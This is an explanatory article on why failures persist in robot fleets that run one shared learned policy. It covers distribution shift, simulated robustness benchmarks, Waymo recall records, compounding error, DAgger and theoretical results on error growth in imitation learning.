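# Unsafe exploration and distribution shift in deployed robot fleets, and why failures persist

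## Robots that share one learned policy

A robot fleet is a group of robots that run the same policy in separate places, usually under one operator. The policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, and sometimes an instruction, into its next actions. For older industrial robots, engineers wrote the policy by hand as a sequence of fixed motions. In many newer fleets, the policy is a neural network trained on data, and it is hard to tell from the network's parameters what a robot will do in a given situation. Robotaxis, warehouse arms, delivery robots and some humanoid robots work this way, at least in part.

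In Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), roboticists at Berkeley distinguish a fleet from a swarm, in which robots cooperate on one job in one space. Robots in a fleet each do their own job and are connected by a shared policy and the data they send back. Any improvement to the policy, or error in it, therefore reaches every robot.

### How a robot gets its policy

In a robot arm that restocks supermarket shelves, for example, the policy takes in a camera image and the joint positions several times a second. It then outputs a small movement, such as moving the hand two centimetres left with the gripper closed. A separate program, the controller, runs much faster and turns that movement into motor commands. Jayaraj (2026), in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*, puts a common industrial control loop at about 1,000 cycles a second.

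Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. A person steers the arm by remote control through several hundred restocking jobs while a computer stores the observation o_t and the person's action a_t at each instant t. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network's parameters θ to shrink the gap between a_t and the policy's own output π_θ(o_t), summed over every stored instant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, with a memory term for policies that must keep track of earlier images. The sum includes only recorded instants, so if no demonstration included spilled oil on the shelf, it does not constrain the policy's output in that situation, but the network will still produce some movement.

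Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the outcomes of its own actions, scored by a reward. When the arm tries to place a carton, the reward is 1 if the carton ends up standing in the right spot and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The arm can find movements that no demonstrator showed it, but only by making attempts, some of which will be bad. Developers therefore do much of this training in simulators, where a dropped jar does no damage.

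A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the cereal on the second shelf") and outputs robot actions. The openly available OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 970,000 recorded episodes of robots handling objects. A supermarket operator would rarely train such a model from scratch. Jayaraj says teams usually take an existing model, tune it on data from their own robots and validate the result on the target machine. The policy in the shop therefore learns from a broad dataset gathered by others and a narrow one from the operator's own robots. Even the broad dataset is small by the standards of language models. Jayaraj cites an estimate by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners of about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data worldwide, compared with roughly a billion hours of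 internet video.

### The cycle of a deployed fleet

Suppose the operator has 500 of these arms in 500 shops. Engineers train a policy, test it on a few arms and release it by copying the same parameter file to all 500. While in service, each arm stores a deployment log, a record of what it sensed, did and achieved. Engineers collect the logs, retrain the policy on them and release a new version that replaces the old one on every arm. They then repeat the cycle with logs from the new version.

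People do much of the work in this loop. They have to label outcomes, because a weight sensor in the shelf can detect that a carton has arrived but not that it is crushed or the wrong brand. They also have to reset the scene after a failed attempt. For example, a shop worker picks the jar off the floor and straightens the row behind it before the arm can continue. In practice sessions, where an arm repeats one task all day, resetting can take more of a person's time than anything else.

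People also intervene, by taking control of a robot or stopping it during a task. In the scheme described on Robohub, robots request help, software assigns the most urgent requests to remote operators, and the operators' actions are added to the training data. Robots can outnumber people by ten to one or more. The Berkeley group scores such a system by its return on human effort, which is roughly the robots' total reward divided by the amount of human action they needed. Human attention is scarce, and a robot that fails without asking for help gets none of it.

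The operator can retrain by pooling all the logs and training a single policy on them. Alternatively, each robot can train on its own log and send back only its parameters, which the operator merges into a single policy. Wang and colleagues put the traffic at terabytes a day for logs and megabytes a day for parameters. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so a plain average of their parameters may work badly. Wang and colleagues' method aligns the units before averaging.

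### How large the fleets are

The best public count of robotaxis comes from safety recalls. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, owns all its cars and must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, how many vehicles each software recall covers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles on software from before November 2024. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from December 2025, lists 3,067, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July 2026, lists 3,871. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the latest number, 4,488 in November 2026. The recalls cover slightly different sets of vehicles, so the growth rate they imply is approximate. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) relays a report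 by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo aims for 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

Warehouse arms are harder to count. Amazon runs more than a million robots, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), but that total includes the wheeled machines that carry shelving. Infobae also reports that an Amazon finance executive expects the number of arms to more than double this year. The arms are not one fleet in the strict sense, because they do different jobs and a policy for one job would be of little use in another. Robin lifts single parcels out of a pile with suction cups, Cardinal packs parcels into carts, and Sparrow, the nearest to the supermarket example, recognises individual products and tops up half-empty bins.

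Humanoid robots get the most news coverage, but their figures are the least certain. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports a count of about 19,100 from a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global. Makers also disagree over whether to count robots with a human torso on wheels. The Chinese company AgiBot, first in both counts, said it had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). These are production and shipment figures, and the robots go to many buyers who may run quite different software on them.

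Few of the humanoids do the same kind of work as the supermarket arm. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% are used in entertainment and 27% in data production and research, compared with 12.8% in manufacturing and 4.9% in logistics. Of the three kinds of fleet, therefore, only the robotaxis have a public record of thousands of machines running shared software while doing paid work among the public.

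### What it means for a failure to persist

A failure mode is a repeatable way of failing, not a single failure event. If the supermarket arms knock over tall glass jars, that is one failure mode, however many jars break. The claim that a failure mode persists in a fleet can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean that all 500 arms have the failure because they all hold the same parameters. A test on one arm is then good evidence about the rest. The Waymo filings list the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect as 100. This figure describes the software the cars carried and does not mean that every car misbehaved.

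Or they may mean that a new version of the policy inherits the failure from the old one. For example, engineers retrain the policy and release the new version, and the arms still knock over tall jars. This can happen even if nobody tried to correct the fault or noticed it. To establish that a failure is inherited, someone has to run successive versions in the same situation and compare the results.

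In the remaining sense, a failure persists by recurring after the operator announces a correction. Evidence of this has to include a dated claim of correction and failures after that date. The current example is Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop these violations, and that most of them came after the company said the remedy was in place. When a failure recurs like this, the correction may never have worked, it may have worked only for the cases engineers had examined, or a later release may have undone it.

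Whether a failure has recurred also depends on how broadly failure modes are defined. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes that recall as similar to an earlier one in 2026 over freeway construction zones. The later recall shows a recurrence only if both problems count as a single failure mode, driving into closed road.

### Policy failures, hardware faults and attacks

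A policy failure occurs when a robot in good working order correctly carries out the policy's action, but the action is wrong. In a hardware fault, the action was right but the robot failed to carry it out, for example because a gripper pad had worn smooth. An operator can tell the two apart by running the same policy on a working arm in front of the same shelf. If the jar falls again, the policy is at fault.

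Jayaraj, who heads hardware engineering at the agricultural-robot company Four Growers, describes how messy diagnosis gets on a working line. Before blaming the policy, a team compares the last good cycle with the failed one and looks for a change in position, in motor current or in the fixture that holds the part. Often the policy's output hasn't changed since the robot passed its acceptance test, but the robot's surroundings have. A small four-legged robot on his bench turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet on the mirrored turn to the left, because its contact with the ground was asymmetric even though the code was symmetric.

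When a robot drops a jar because a pad is worn, whether to call it a policy failure or a hardware fault is a matter of convention. A sensible convention is to call it a policy failure if the wear is within the tolerance the operator permits, since the policy ought to cope with that much wear, and a hardware fault if the pad was overdue for replacement.

In a cyberattack, someone deliberately alters a robot's software, training data or sensor input. An attacker who controls the update channel can reach every robot at once, so a fleet-wide failure does not by itself show that the shared policy is at fault. To fix the problem, the operator has to shut the attacker out, which more training data will not do.

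Robotaxi software mixes learned networks with rules that engineers wrote, and the public filings seldom identify which part failed. In its school-bus filing, Waymo traced the behaviour to a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The change interacted with an older feature designed to keep the cars from obstructing buses. Waymo did not state whether either was a learned component. For the construction zones, it wrote that the cars gave too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, the car detected the water and drove on at reduced speed, so perception was not at fault. The report does not identify whether a network or a rule made that choice. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in all three filings. The robotaxi record is therefore good evidence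 about faults in shared software, but weaker evidence about learned policies in particular.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting failures to persist in fleets with learned policies runs as follows.

1. Robots in service meet conditions that their training data lacked.
2. In such a condition, all copies of the policy fail alike.
3. The fleet's deployment logs lack the correction, that is, the action that would have worked.
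4. Collecting the correction by trial on physical robots is dangerous.
5. After a new version goes out, the operator has difficulty confirming that the failure is gone.

If all five hold, an operator can retrain on the fleet's own records release after release and still keep the failure.

Hardly anyone in robotics disputes that there is an endless supply of rare situations that no dataset includes. Robohub calls this the problem of the long tail. How often robots encounter these situations, and how badly they then perform, are still open questions.

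The second premise is almost trivially true for identical software with identical inputs, but inputs differ across 500 shops. Jayaraj observes that in manipulation, a fault on one line often does not carry over to the next because every customer's process is different. The premise therefore holds only if the same troublesome condition occurs in many places.

The third premise fails when a remote operator takes over and sets the jar down safely, because the log then includes the missing action. The premise can hold only where nobody intervened or where someone merely stopped the arm.

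An operator can challenge the fourth premise by staging the trial with plastic jars or in a simulator, but it is then unclear how much of what the arm learns will hold for glass. The third and fourth premises also depend on each other. Nobody needs to gather the correction by trial if the logs already contain it, and if trials are safe, operators can fill gaps in the logs given enough time and money.

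The fifth differs from the others because it would cause trouble even for an operator who had found the right correction. A failure that was already rare can go weeks without recurring purely by chance.

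## Distribution shift after deployment

The argument's first premise is that deployed robots meet conditions that were missing from their training data. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift. There are several kinds, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Four kinds of shift

Treat one restocking job by the supermarket arm as a chain of random steps. The job starts in a state s_0, which describes the positions of the arm and every object, drawn from a distribution ρ. At each instant t, the cameras and joint sensors turn the state s_t into an observation o_t with probability O(o_t | s_t). The policy picks an action a_t, given the observation and the goal g, with probability π(a_t | o_t, g). The arm and the shelf then move to a new state with probability T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), where T stands for the dynamics. The probability of the whole job is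 the product of these terms:

p(job) = ρ(s_0) × ∏_t O(o_t | s_t) · π(a_t | o_t, g) · T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Recorded demonstrations follow the same formula, with the demonstrator's choices in place of π. Distribution shift means that p(job) differs between the shop and the recordings. Because p(job) is a product, at least one of its factors must also differ.

**Changed inputs** are changes in ρ or O. They occur when, for example, a shop installs dimmer lights, a manufacturer redesigns a cereal box, or someone knocks the camera.

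**Changed dynamics** are changes in T. For example, condensation makes bottles from the chiller slip in the gripper, or an ageing motor carries out only 80% of each commanded movement.

**Changed goals** are changes in g. For example, if a shop manager now wants the oldest cartons at the front, a job that used to count as a success is now a mistake.

**Shift caused by the robot's own actions** arises because the learned policy π acts differently from the demonstrator. For example, an arm might nudge a row of jars and leave one leaning, which no demonstrator did, and then have to work around it. This shift can happen even in a shop that otherwise matches the training data, and it tends to grow as one small error leads to the next.

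Some cases involve two kinds of shift. Suppose a cleaner's trolley hits the arm's mount and turns it by ten degrees, but the ceiling camera doesn't move. The image now shows the arm at an unfamiliar angle, so the inputs have changed. If the arm measures its movements relative to its mount, the command "two centimetres left" also sends the hand in a different direction, so the dynamics have changed too. Training on more varied images would address only the change in inputs.

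### When the scene changes

In a simulator, researchers can change one factor and hold the others fixed. Many use LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate, divided into four suites of ten. The best VLAs succeed in well over 90% of their attempts.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much those scores depend on the exact scene by running ten models while changing one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the layout of objects, the lighting, the background, the wording of the instruction, or the noise in the images. In the worst cases, success fell from about 95% to below 30%. The VLA π0, for example, dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT, a retuned version of OpenVLA, fell less, from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% under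 the same two changes. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, although their camera settings include doubling the distance to the scene.

Changes in lighting and background hurt most models' performance less, partly because a second camera on the arm's wrist films the object up close. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and kept the wrist camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

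Rewording the instruction also did little damage, but worryingly, this was because the models often ignored it. A policy that ignores its instruction will look robust to rewording but fail when the goal changes. Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one suite. They then changed the goal, asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the models often kept fetching the original object.

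Scores on the benchmark's 10,030 altered tasks have since risen. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% in 2025. In 2026, *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues) reported 80.0% for ABot-M0, a VLA trained only on the original tasks. *StellaVLA* reported 85.1% that year, and the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* reported 89.6%.

Many models still do worst when the camera or the arm's starting pose changes. ABot-M0 scores 65.7% when the camera moves and 60.8% when the arm starts elsewhere, compared with 94.9% under changed lighting. The model in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) scores 73.5% with new starting poses but only 41.5% with new camera positions. StellaVLA, which works from an example demonstration, gained 23.5 points over its baseline on camera changes but only 0.1 on changed layouts, where the positions in the example no longer match the scene. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) reverses the usual pattern, scoring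 77.2% on camera changes and only 53.5% on lighting.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because most of the scores come from the models' own developers and results depend heavily on the test set-up. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists π0 at 53.6% on this benchmark and at 69.4% in a rerun. The two runs differ by 47 points on camera changes alone.

### Faults a camera can and cannot see

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes the scene around the robot. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept the tasks and objects fixed and changed the robot's hardware and setup. They simulated 11 such changes at five levels of severity and tested nine models with 500 attempts per condition, 881,500 attempts in all.

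Average success fell from 0.932 on the unaltered robot to 0.914 at the first level, 0.845 at the second, 0.767 at the third, 0.591 at the fourth and 0.509 at the fifth. These averages cover eight of the nine models because the ninth could run only one suite. Attempts within a task tend to succeed or fail together, so Cui and colleagues based their margins of error on tasks instead of single attempts. The 95% interval for the third level is 0.742 to 0.789.

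The changes differ widely in their effects at that middle level:

| Change | Size at the middle level | Visible to a camera? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 20 degrees around the workspace, 1.2 times farther or nearer | Yes | 0.448 |
| Scene camera twisted in place | 10 degrees | Yes | 0.596 |
| Robot's base shifted | 5 cm and 10 degrees | Yes | 0.692 |
| Camera-to-arm calibration error | 10 degrees | No | 0.752 |
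| Different lens on scene camera | 8 degrees wider or narrower | Yes | 0.777 |
| Control loop at another rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | No | 0.786 |
| Table raised or lowered (two suites) | 4 cm | Yes | 0.846 |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | Barely | 0.846 |
| Wrist camera shifted | 4 degrees and 10 mm | Yes | 0.890 |
| Movements too strong or too weak | 20% | No | 0.908 |
| Noise in the arm's reported position | 10 mm and 2 degrees | No | 0.931 |

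Hidden objects don't fully explain why performance drops when a camera moves. Cui and colleagues found the object hidden in about 5% of the attempts with altered cameras. OpenVLA-OFT fell to 0.23 on one suite at the fourth level of camera movement, even though every object it needed was in view.

The third column shows whether introducing a fault changes any camera image while the arm and objects stay still. Cui and colleagues call the fault observable if an image changes and latent if none does. A calibration error is latent because it rotates each commanded movement without altering the first image. With an error of 10 degrees, a command to move two centimetres puts the hand about 3.5 millimetres from where it should be.

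The two types respond differently to training. Cui and colleagues compared ordinary OpenVLA-OFT with a version that Fei and colleagues had trained further on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. The extra training raised success from 0.590 to 0.787 when the scene camera moved and from 0.701 to 0.867 when it twisted. Under the calibration error, success was 0.673 without the extra training and 0.663 with it. The two versions differed by no more than 0.02 on the other latent faults.

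Training on images could not be expected to help with a latent fault, because the correct action depends on something the images do not show. Suppose two arms face identical shelves and receive identical images, but one turns every commanded movement ten degrees clockwise and the other turns it ten degrees anticlockwise. They need different commands to move straight ahead. A policy that relies on the current image gives both the same command, so it must be wrong for at least one. Training on altered scenes teaches a network that many different images can call for the same action, which does not help it tell the two arms apart.

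The argument strictly applies only to the first movement. After that, the images show the hand's drift and the policy can correct it, which is probably why a 10-degree error eliminates only a fifth of the successes. The form of the commands may matter too. The model X-VLA outputs a target position for the hand instead of a small step, so it can keep moving the hand toward that target. It scored 0.968 with calibration errors, close to its normal 0.976. But its training data also differs from the other models', so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

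Visibility is only part of the explanation. The extra training helped with little beyond the kinds of changes it included. It varied the scene camera but not the wrist camera, and it brought no gain on wrist-camera shifts, even though these are fully visible.

One result in the table, the effect of noise in the reported position of the hand, is in dispute. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs against 22 changes in 93,800 simulated attempts, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Noise in the hand's reported position was the second most damaging change, leaving the models with 39% of their normal success on average. In LIBERO-RIG, such noise barely reduced success, though both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Chen and colleagues used larger rotation errors, and they imposed one time limit and one planning interval on every model, whereas Cui and colleagues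 mostly kept each model's own settings. Either difference might explain the conflict. One model in *LIBERO-MOR* also lost about a third of its success under the mildest motion blur and hardly any more under the strongest, so something besides the blur may have contributed.

Even in LIBERO-RIG, position noise is harmless only when it is limited to the position reported to the policy. When Cui and colleagues fed 2 cm of noise into the controller that drives the joints, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one suite dropped to 0.470, compared with 0.960 when only the reported position was noisy.

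The two groups agree that delay is dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that late commands cut the models' success rate to 48% of normal. Cui and colleagues found in an early trial that a 400-millisecond delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of their final benchmark because an engineer can fix the problem without changing the policy, by making the arm settle and take a new image before it plans again.

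### A fleet of slightly different robots

The 500 supermarket arms share one parameter file, but each has its own camera bracket, motors and gripper pads. In the notation above, π is the same for every arm, while O and T differ from arm to arm and drift over time. One arm is therefore a good stand-in for the others only to the extent that their hardware is alike.

A fleet average can hide this. Suppose a fleet has 400 arms at LIBERO-RIG's first level of severity, 75 at the third and 25 at the fifth, and each arm succeeds at the average rate for its level. The fleet then succeeds in 87% of its jobs, but the worst 25 arms succeed in only 51%. They make up 5% of the fleet and account for 19% of its failures. A manager who sees only the 87% might order a new version of the policy when it would be cheaper to service those 25 arms.

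Latent faults also complicate retraining. Suppose remote operators take over the two arms with opposite calibration errors and steer each one correctly. The images from the two arms are nearly identical, but one operator's commands point ten degrees left of straight ahead and the other's point ten degrees right. If training minimises the squared error between the policy's output and the recorded commands, training on both logs pulls the policy towards the average command, which is to go straight ahead, the original mistake on both arms.

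Measuring the fault and correcting for it works better. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations on arms with a calibration error, rotating each command by an equal and opposite angle to cancel the error. The replays succeeded about as often as on a faultless arm, even with the most severe error. An operator who knows each arm's error could apply the same correction in the software between the policy and the motors, without new training data.

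When Cui and colleagues replayed demonstrations with worn gripper pads, success stayed at 89% to 100% of its normal rate, but with pads 25% too large, it fell to between 37% and 72%. In one task, the gripper picked up a mug but dropped it on the way to the microwave. Replays can't adapt their grip as a policy might, so these figures don't apply directly to a learned policy. They suggest, however, that a technician who fits slightly different replacement pads could cause a larger shift than wear from months of use.

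### Whether more varied data would remove the problem

One objection is that these results only show that the training data were too narrow, and there is good evidence for it. After Fei and colleagues trained a model on altered scenes, success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Later scores on LIBERO-Plus also show that models can improve a great deal without training on the benchmark's own altered scenes. More varied data may well be enough for changes that developers can foresee and cameras can capture.

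The gains in the same experiment were uneven. Success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, even though the training data and the test came from the same pipeline.

More varied training data can also reduce performance elsewhere. In a pilot study, Cui and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. The model improved on camera faults in the two suites that supplied the demonstrations but did no better on latent faults. When nothing was altered, its success rate on the suite of long tasks fell to 0.69. Retraining on a second mixture with more long tasks brought this back up to 0.85 but lost most of the gains on camera faults. Neither retrained version beat the original model overall.

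A stronger form of the objection is that developers should also vary the latent faults, by training on simulated arms with many different calibration errors and motor strengths. Neither Fei and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tried this, so their results do not count against it. But the argument about the two arms implies that such data can help only if the policy can identify which arm it is driving, for example by remembering how the hand moved after its last few commands. A policy that processes one image at a time has no such information when it starts a job, however much data its developers collect.

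### What the simulations leave open

These experiments show how much a change of a given size can reduce success in a simulator, but not how often real robots undergo such changes. Cui and colleagues state that their severity levels do not represent measured drift, so nobody can infer from their results whether a typical arm is at the first level or the fourth after a year in a shop.

The benchmarks also apply one change at a time, so their results probably overstate how well old machines with several small faults will perform. Two independent faults that leave 80% and 60% of successes intact should together leave 48%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, and it consistently did worse than independence would predict.

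The simulations may also be too harsh or too lenient in other ways. All the tests in LIBERO-RIG use one model of arm, and objects stay put unless the arm moves them, whereas shoppers reach across shelves. The simulator only approximates friction and contact forces, which matters most for wet bottles and worn pads. Chen and colleagues varied the mass and friction of objects by factors of up to two and found that models kept about 70% of their normal success, but the friction was still simulated. All failures also score the same, whether the arm runs out of time or smashes a jar.

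The robotaxi record comes from real streets, but Waymo's recall filings do not show whether the training data lacked the conditions in which the cars failed. For robot arms, an operator could measure the camera angle and calibration error of every arm in a fleet and compare them with its success rate. This would show how far real arms drift and how much of the fleet's failure rate the drift explains.

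## How small errors lead a robot into unfamiliar states

When the supermarket arm nudges a jar and leaves it leaning, the mistake puts the arm in a situation its training data does not cover, so its next movement is likely to be worse than the last. Compounding error is this process, in which small action errors grow over a task as each one takes the robot further from its training data.

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) traces the problem to the usual machine learning assumption that a program's predictions do not affect the examples it receives next. This is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs, but it fails for a robot's policy because each action helps determine the next camera image.

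### How the cost grows with the length of a job

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived an upper limit on the damage from a policy's errors, and this limit grows with the square of the number of steps. In a job of T steps, each step has a cost between 0 (all is well) and 1 (as bad as possible). The error rate ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured on the states the demonstrator visits.

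The derivation follows the first error. Until then the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so the arm is still in familiar states, and the chance that the first error falls on step t is at most ε. From there, assume the worst: step t and every later step cost 1, which makes T − t + 1 costly steps. Summing over all possible times of the first error gives

extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε · (T − t + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

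The sum is about half of εT² because the errors in it are spread evenly over the job. The full εT² also covers a policy whose errors cluster at the start, where each one can disrupt the most remaining steps.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is 20 seconds of work at five actions a second, the sum is about 5 spoiled steps and the bound is 10. If each error spoiled only its own step, the total would be εT, or 0.1. The 5 is an average across jobs. About 90% of them contain no error, and the rest lose around half their steps. Doubling the length of a job roughly quadruples the sum, to about 20.

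*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. It is still a worst case, because an arm can nudge a carton and straighten it two steps later without spoiling the job. Bagnell therefore suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can keep causing trouble, which may be much shorter than the job.

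### Why more demonstrations may not help

Ross and colleagues tested the idea in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person drove some laps, and a simple linear policy learned from them to choose a steering angle based on the screen image. According to Bagnell, the policy fell off three or four times a lap, and kept falling however many more laps the person demonstrated.

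The policy failed because the person's laps were all very similar, and a good driver hardly ever shows how to get back from the edge. Bagnell rules out two other common explanations. The policy was not too simple, since a linear one is adequate for this track. It also had not merely memorised its training data, because its error on demonstrations held back from training was nearly as low as its training error.

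In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The learned policy sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because its training data had no examples of getting clear from that position.

An engineer who scores the supermarket policy on held-out demonstrations likewise measures ε on states the demonstrators visited. The engineer could get an excellent score and still learn almost nothing from it about what the arm does once a jar is leaning.

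### Labels on the robot's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows.

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs that policy, and a computer records the states it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken. The computer stores this label, but the robot carries out its own action and so continues into whatever trouble it was heading for.
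4. Engineers add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds the demonstrator can also take some of the actions, which keeps the dataset from filling up with states that only a very bad policy would reach. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

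To see why the growth slows, let ε now be the error rate on the policy's own states. Imagine that the policy runs the first part of a job and the demonstrator finishes it. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover one step later raises the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the policy errs on that step. It takes T such moves to get from a job done entirely by the demonstrator to one done entirely by the policy, so

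extra cost ≤ uTε

If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake in three extra steps, u is 3, and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. If the arm has knocked the jar to the floor, nobody can recover, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT². Labeling the robot's own states therefore reduces the bound's growth to order εT only where a competent person could still complete the task.

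The two values of ε also differ, because a policy trained with DAgger has to match the demonstrator in a wider range of states, so its error rate may be higher. The formal guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a convex training problem, which deep networks don't have. Even when these conditions hold, it ensures only that one of the policies produced during training is good, not necessarily the last.

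Bagnell reports that the method often works well outside these conditions. His colleagues used it to train a small aircraft that flew through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. The aircraft tended to crash sideways into a tree it had already dodged and could no longer see, while it was avoiding another. Bagnell suggests adding memory, since the policy reacted only to what was currently in view.

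DAgger requires a lot of work from the demonstrator. Twenty rounds of the kart game take about 20,000 labels. The Mario policy took 100,000, and the planning program supplied them all by reading the game's internal state. A person labelling the supermarket arm would have to judge the right small movement several times a second, without feeling the arm respond, while a half-trained policy moves real glass. In HG-DAgger, a later variant often used as a baseline, the person takes the controls instead.

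DAgger also counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, whether the robot's hand is over an empty shelf or next to a jar. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) describes a method that weighs errors by their consequences. In Bagnell's description, it replaces the label for the best action with an estimate of how hard it would be for the teacher to recover. This better reflects what an operator cares about, but the estimates require more data and computation.

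### When actions are continuous

The analysis so far counts an error whenever the network picks a different action from the demonstrator, which suits a choice between "left" and "right". An arm's movement is continuous, and a network almost never outputs exactly the demonstrator's numbers, so ε is close to 1 and the bound εT² is useless. For an arm, it matters how far the network's movement is from the demonstrator's and whether later steps shrink or magnify that difference.

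*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a robot's error when imitating a demonstrator can grow exponentially even under favorable conditions. In the problems it studies, the machine is stable, so the effect of a push fades exponentially fast, both when the machine is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. The demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, so it takes similar actions in similar states. A learner can make its error on the demonstrations small. But for any method that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, there is at least one problem where the error in use exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows like 1.05^T over T steps, until the error in use reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. Adding random noise of a fixed size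 to the policy's actions does not help.

The theorem limits the kind of policy but not the training method, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings with scored outcomes and makes no new attempts. The scores do not help here, because the recordings still contain only the demonstrator's states.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when a machine is unstable if left alone and can move in enough dimensions, there are some problems where no method that learns only from the demonstrator's recordings can keep errors from growing exponentially.

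### Two machines with identical recordings

A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Let y be a hand's offset along its intended path and x its offset to the side. On machine A, the sideways offset at the next step is 1.2x + 0.3y plus the sideways command. On machine B, it is −0.95x + 0.3y plus the command. In the demonstrations x is always zero, and the demonstrator keeps it there on both machines by commanding −0.3y, so the recordings from the two machines are identical.

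Now suppose the learned policy makes a tiny sideways error. It has copied the −0.3y from the demonstrations, but it must also respond to x, which was always zero in them. Near zero, any smooth policy's response to x is roughly a fixed multiple of x, say ax. Each step then multiplies the offset by 1.2 + a on machine A and by −0.95 + a on machine B. The offset fades only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide, but the two multipliers are always 2.15 apart, so at least one must lie outside it.

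The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes the offset grow by 7.5% per step on both machines. After 100 steps, an error of 0.01 millimetres grows to 14 millimetres.

Both machines would have been stable without any control. On machine A, a sideways offset pushes y the other way, and the 0.3y term pulls the hand back. Copying the demonstrator's −0.3y cancels that pull, so the imitation removes the machine's stability. The demonstrator on each machine knows how to correct a sideways offset but never had to demonstrate the correction. An engineer who knew which machine they had could choose a value of *a* that keeps it stable.

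The full proof creates the initial error by adding a first movement that no learner can copy exactly. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their construction, ordinary behaviour cloning's error in use grew during training even as it improved on held-out demonstrations. Sending random commands worked better than every learned policy they tried, because the machine recovers from random pushes.

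### Ways around the exponential growth

**Action chunking** means that the policy outputs several actions from one observation and the robot carries them out before taking another observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks keep the error in use within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, however long the job. The result holds if the machine is stable when left alone and the learned policy would be stable on some model of the machine, even an inaccurate one. During a chunk the policy cannot react to its own small errors, so the machine's stability has time to shrink them.

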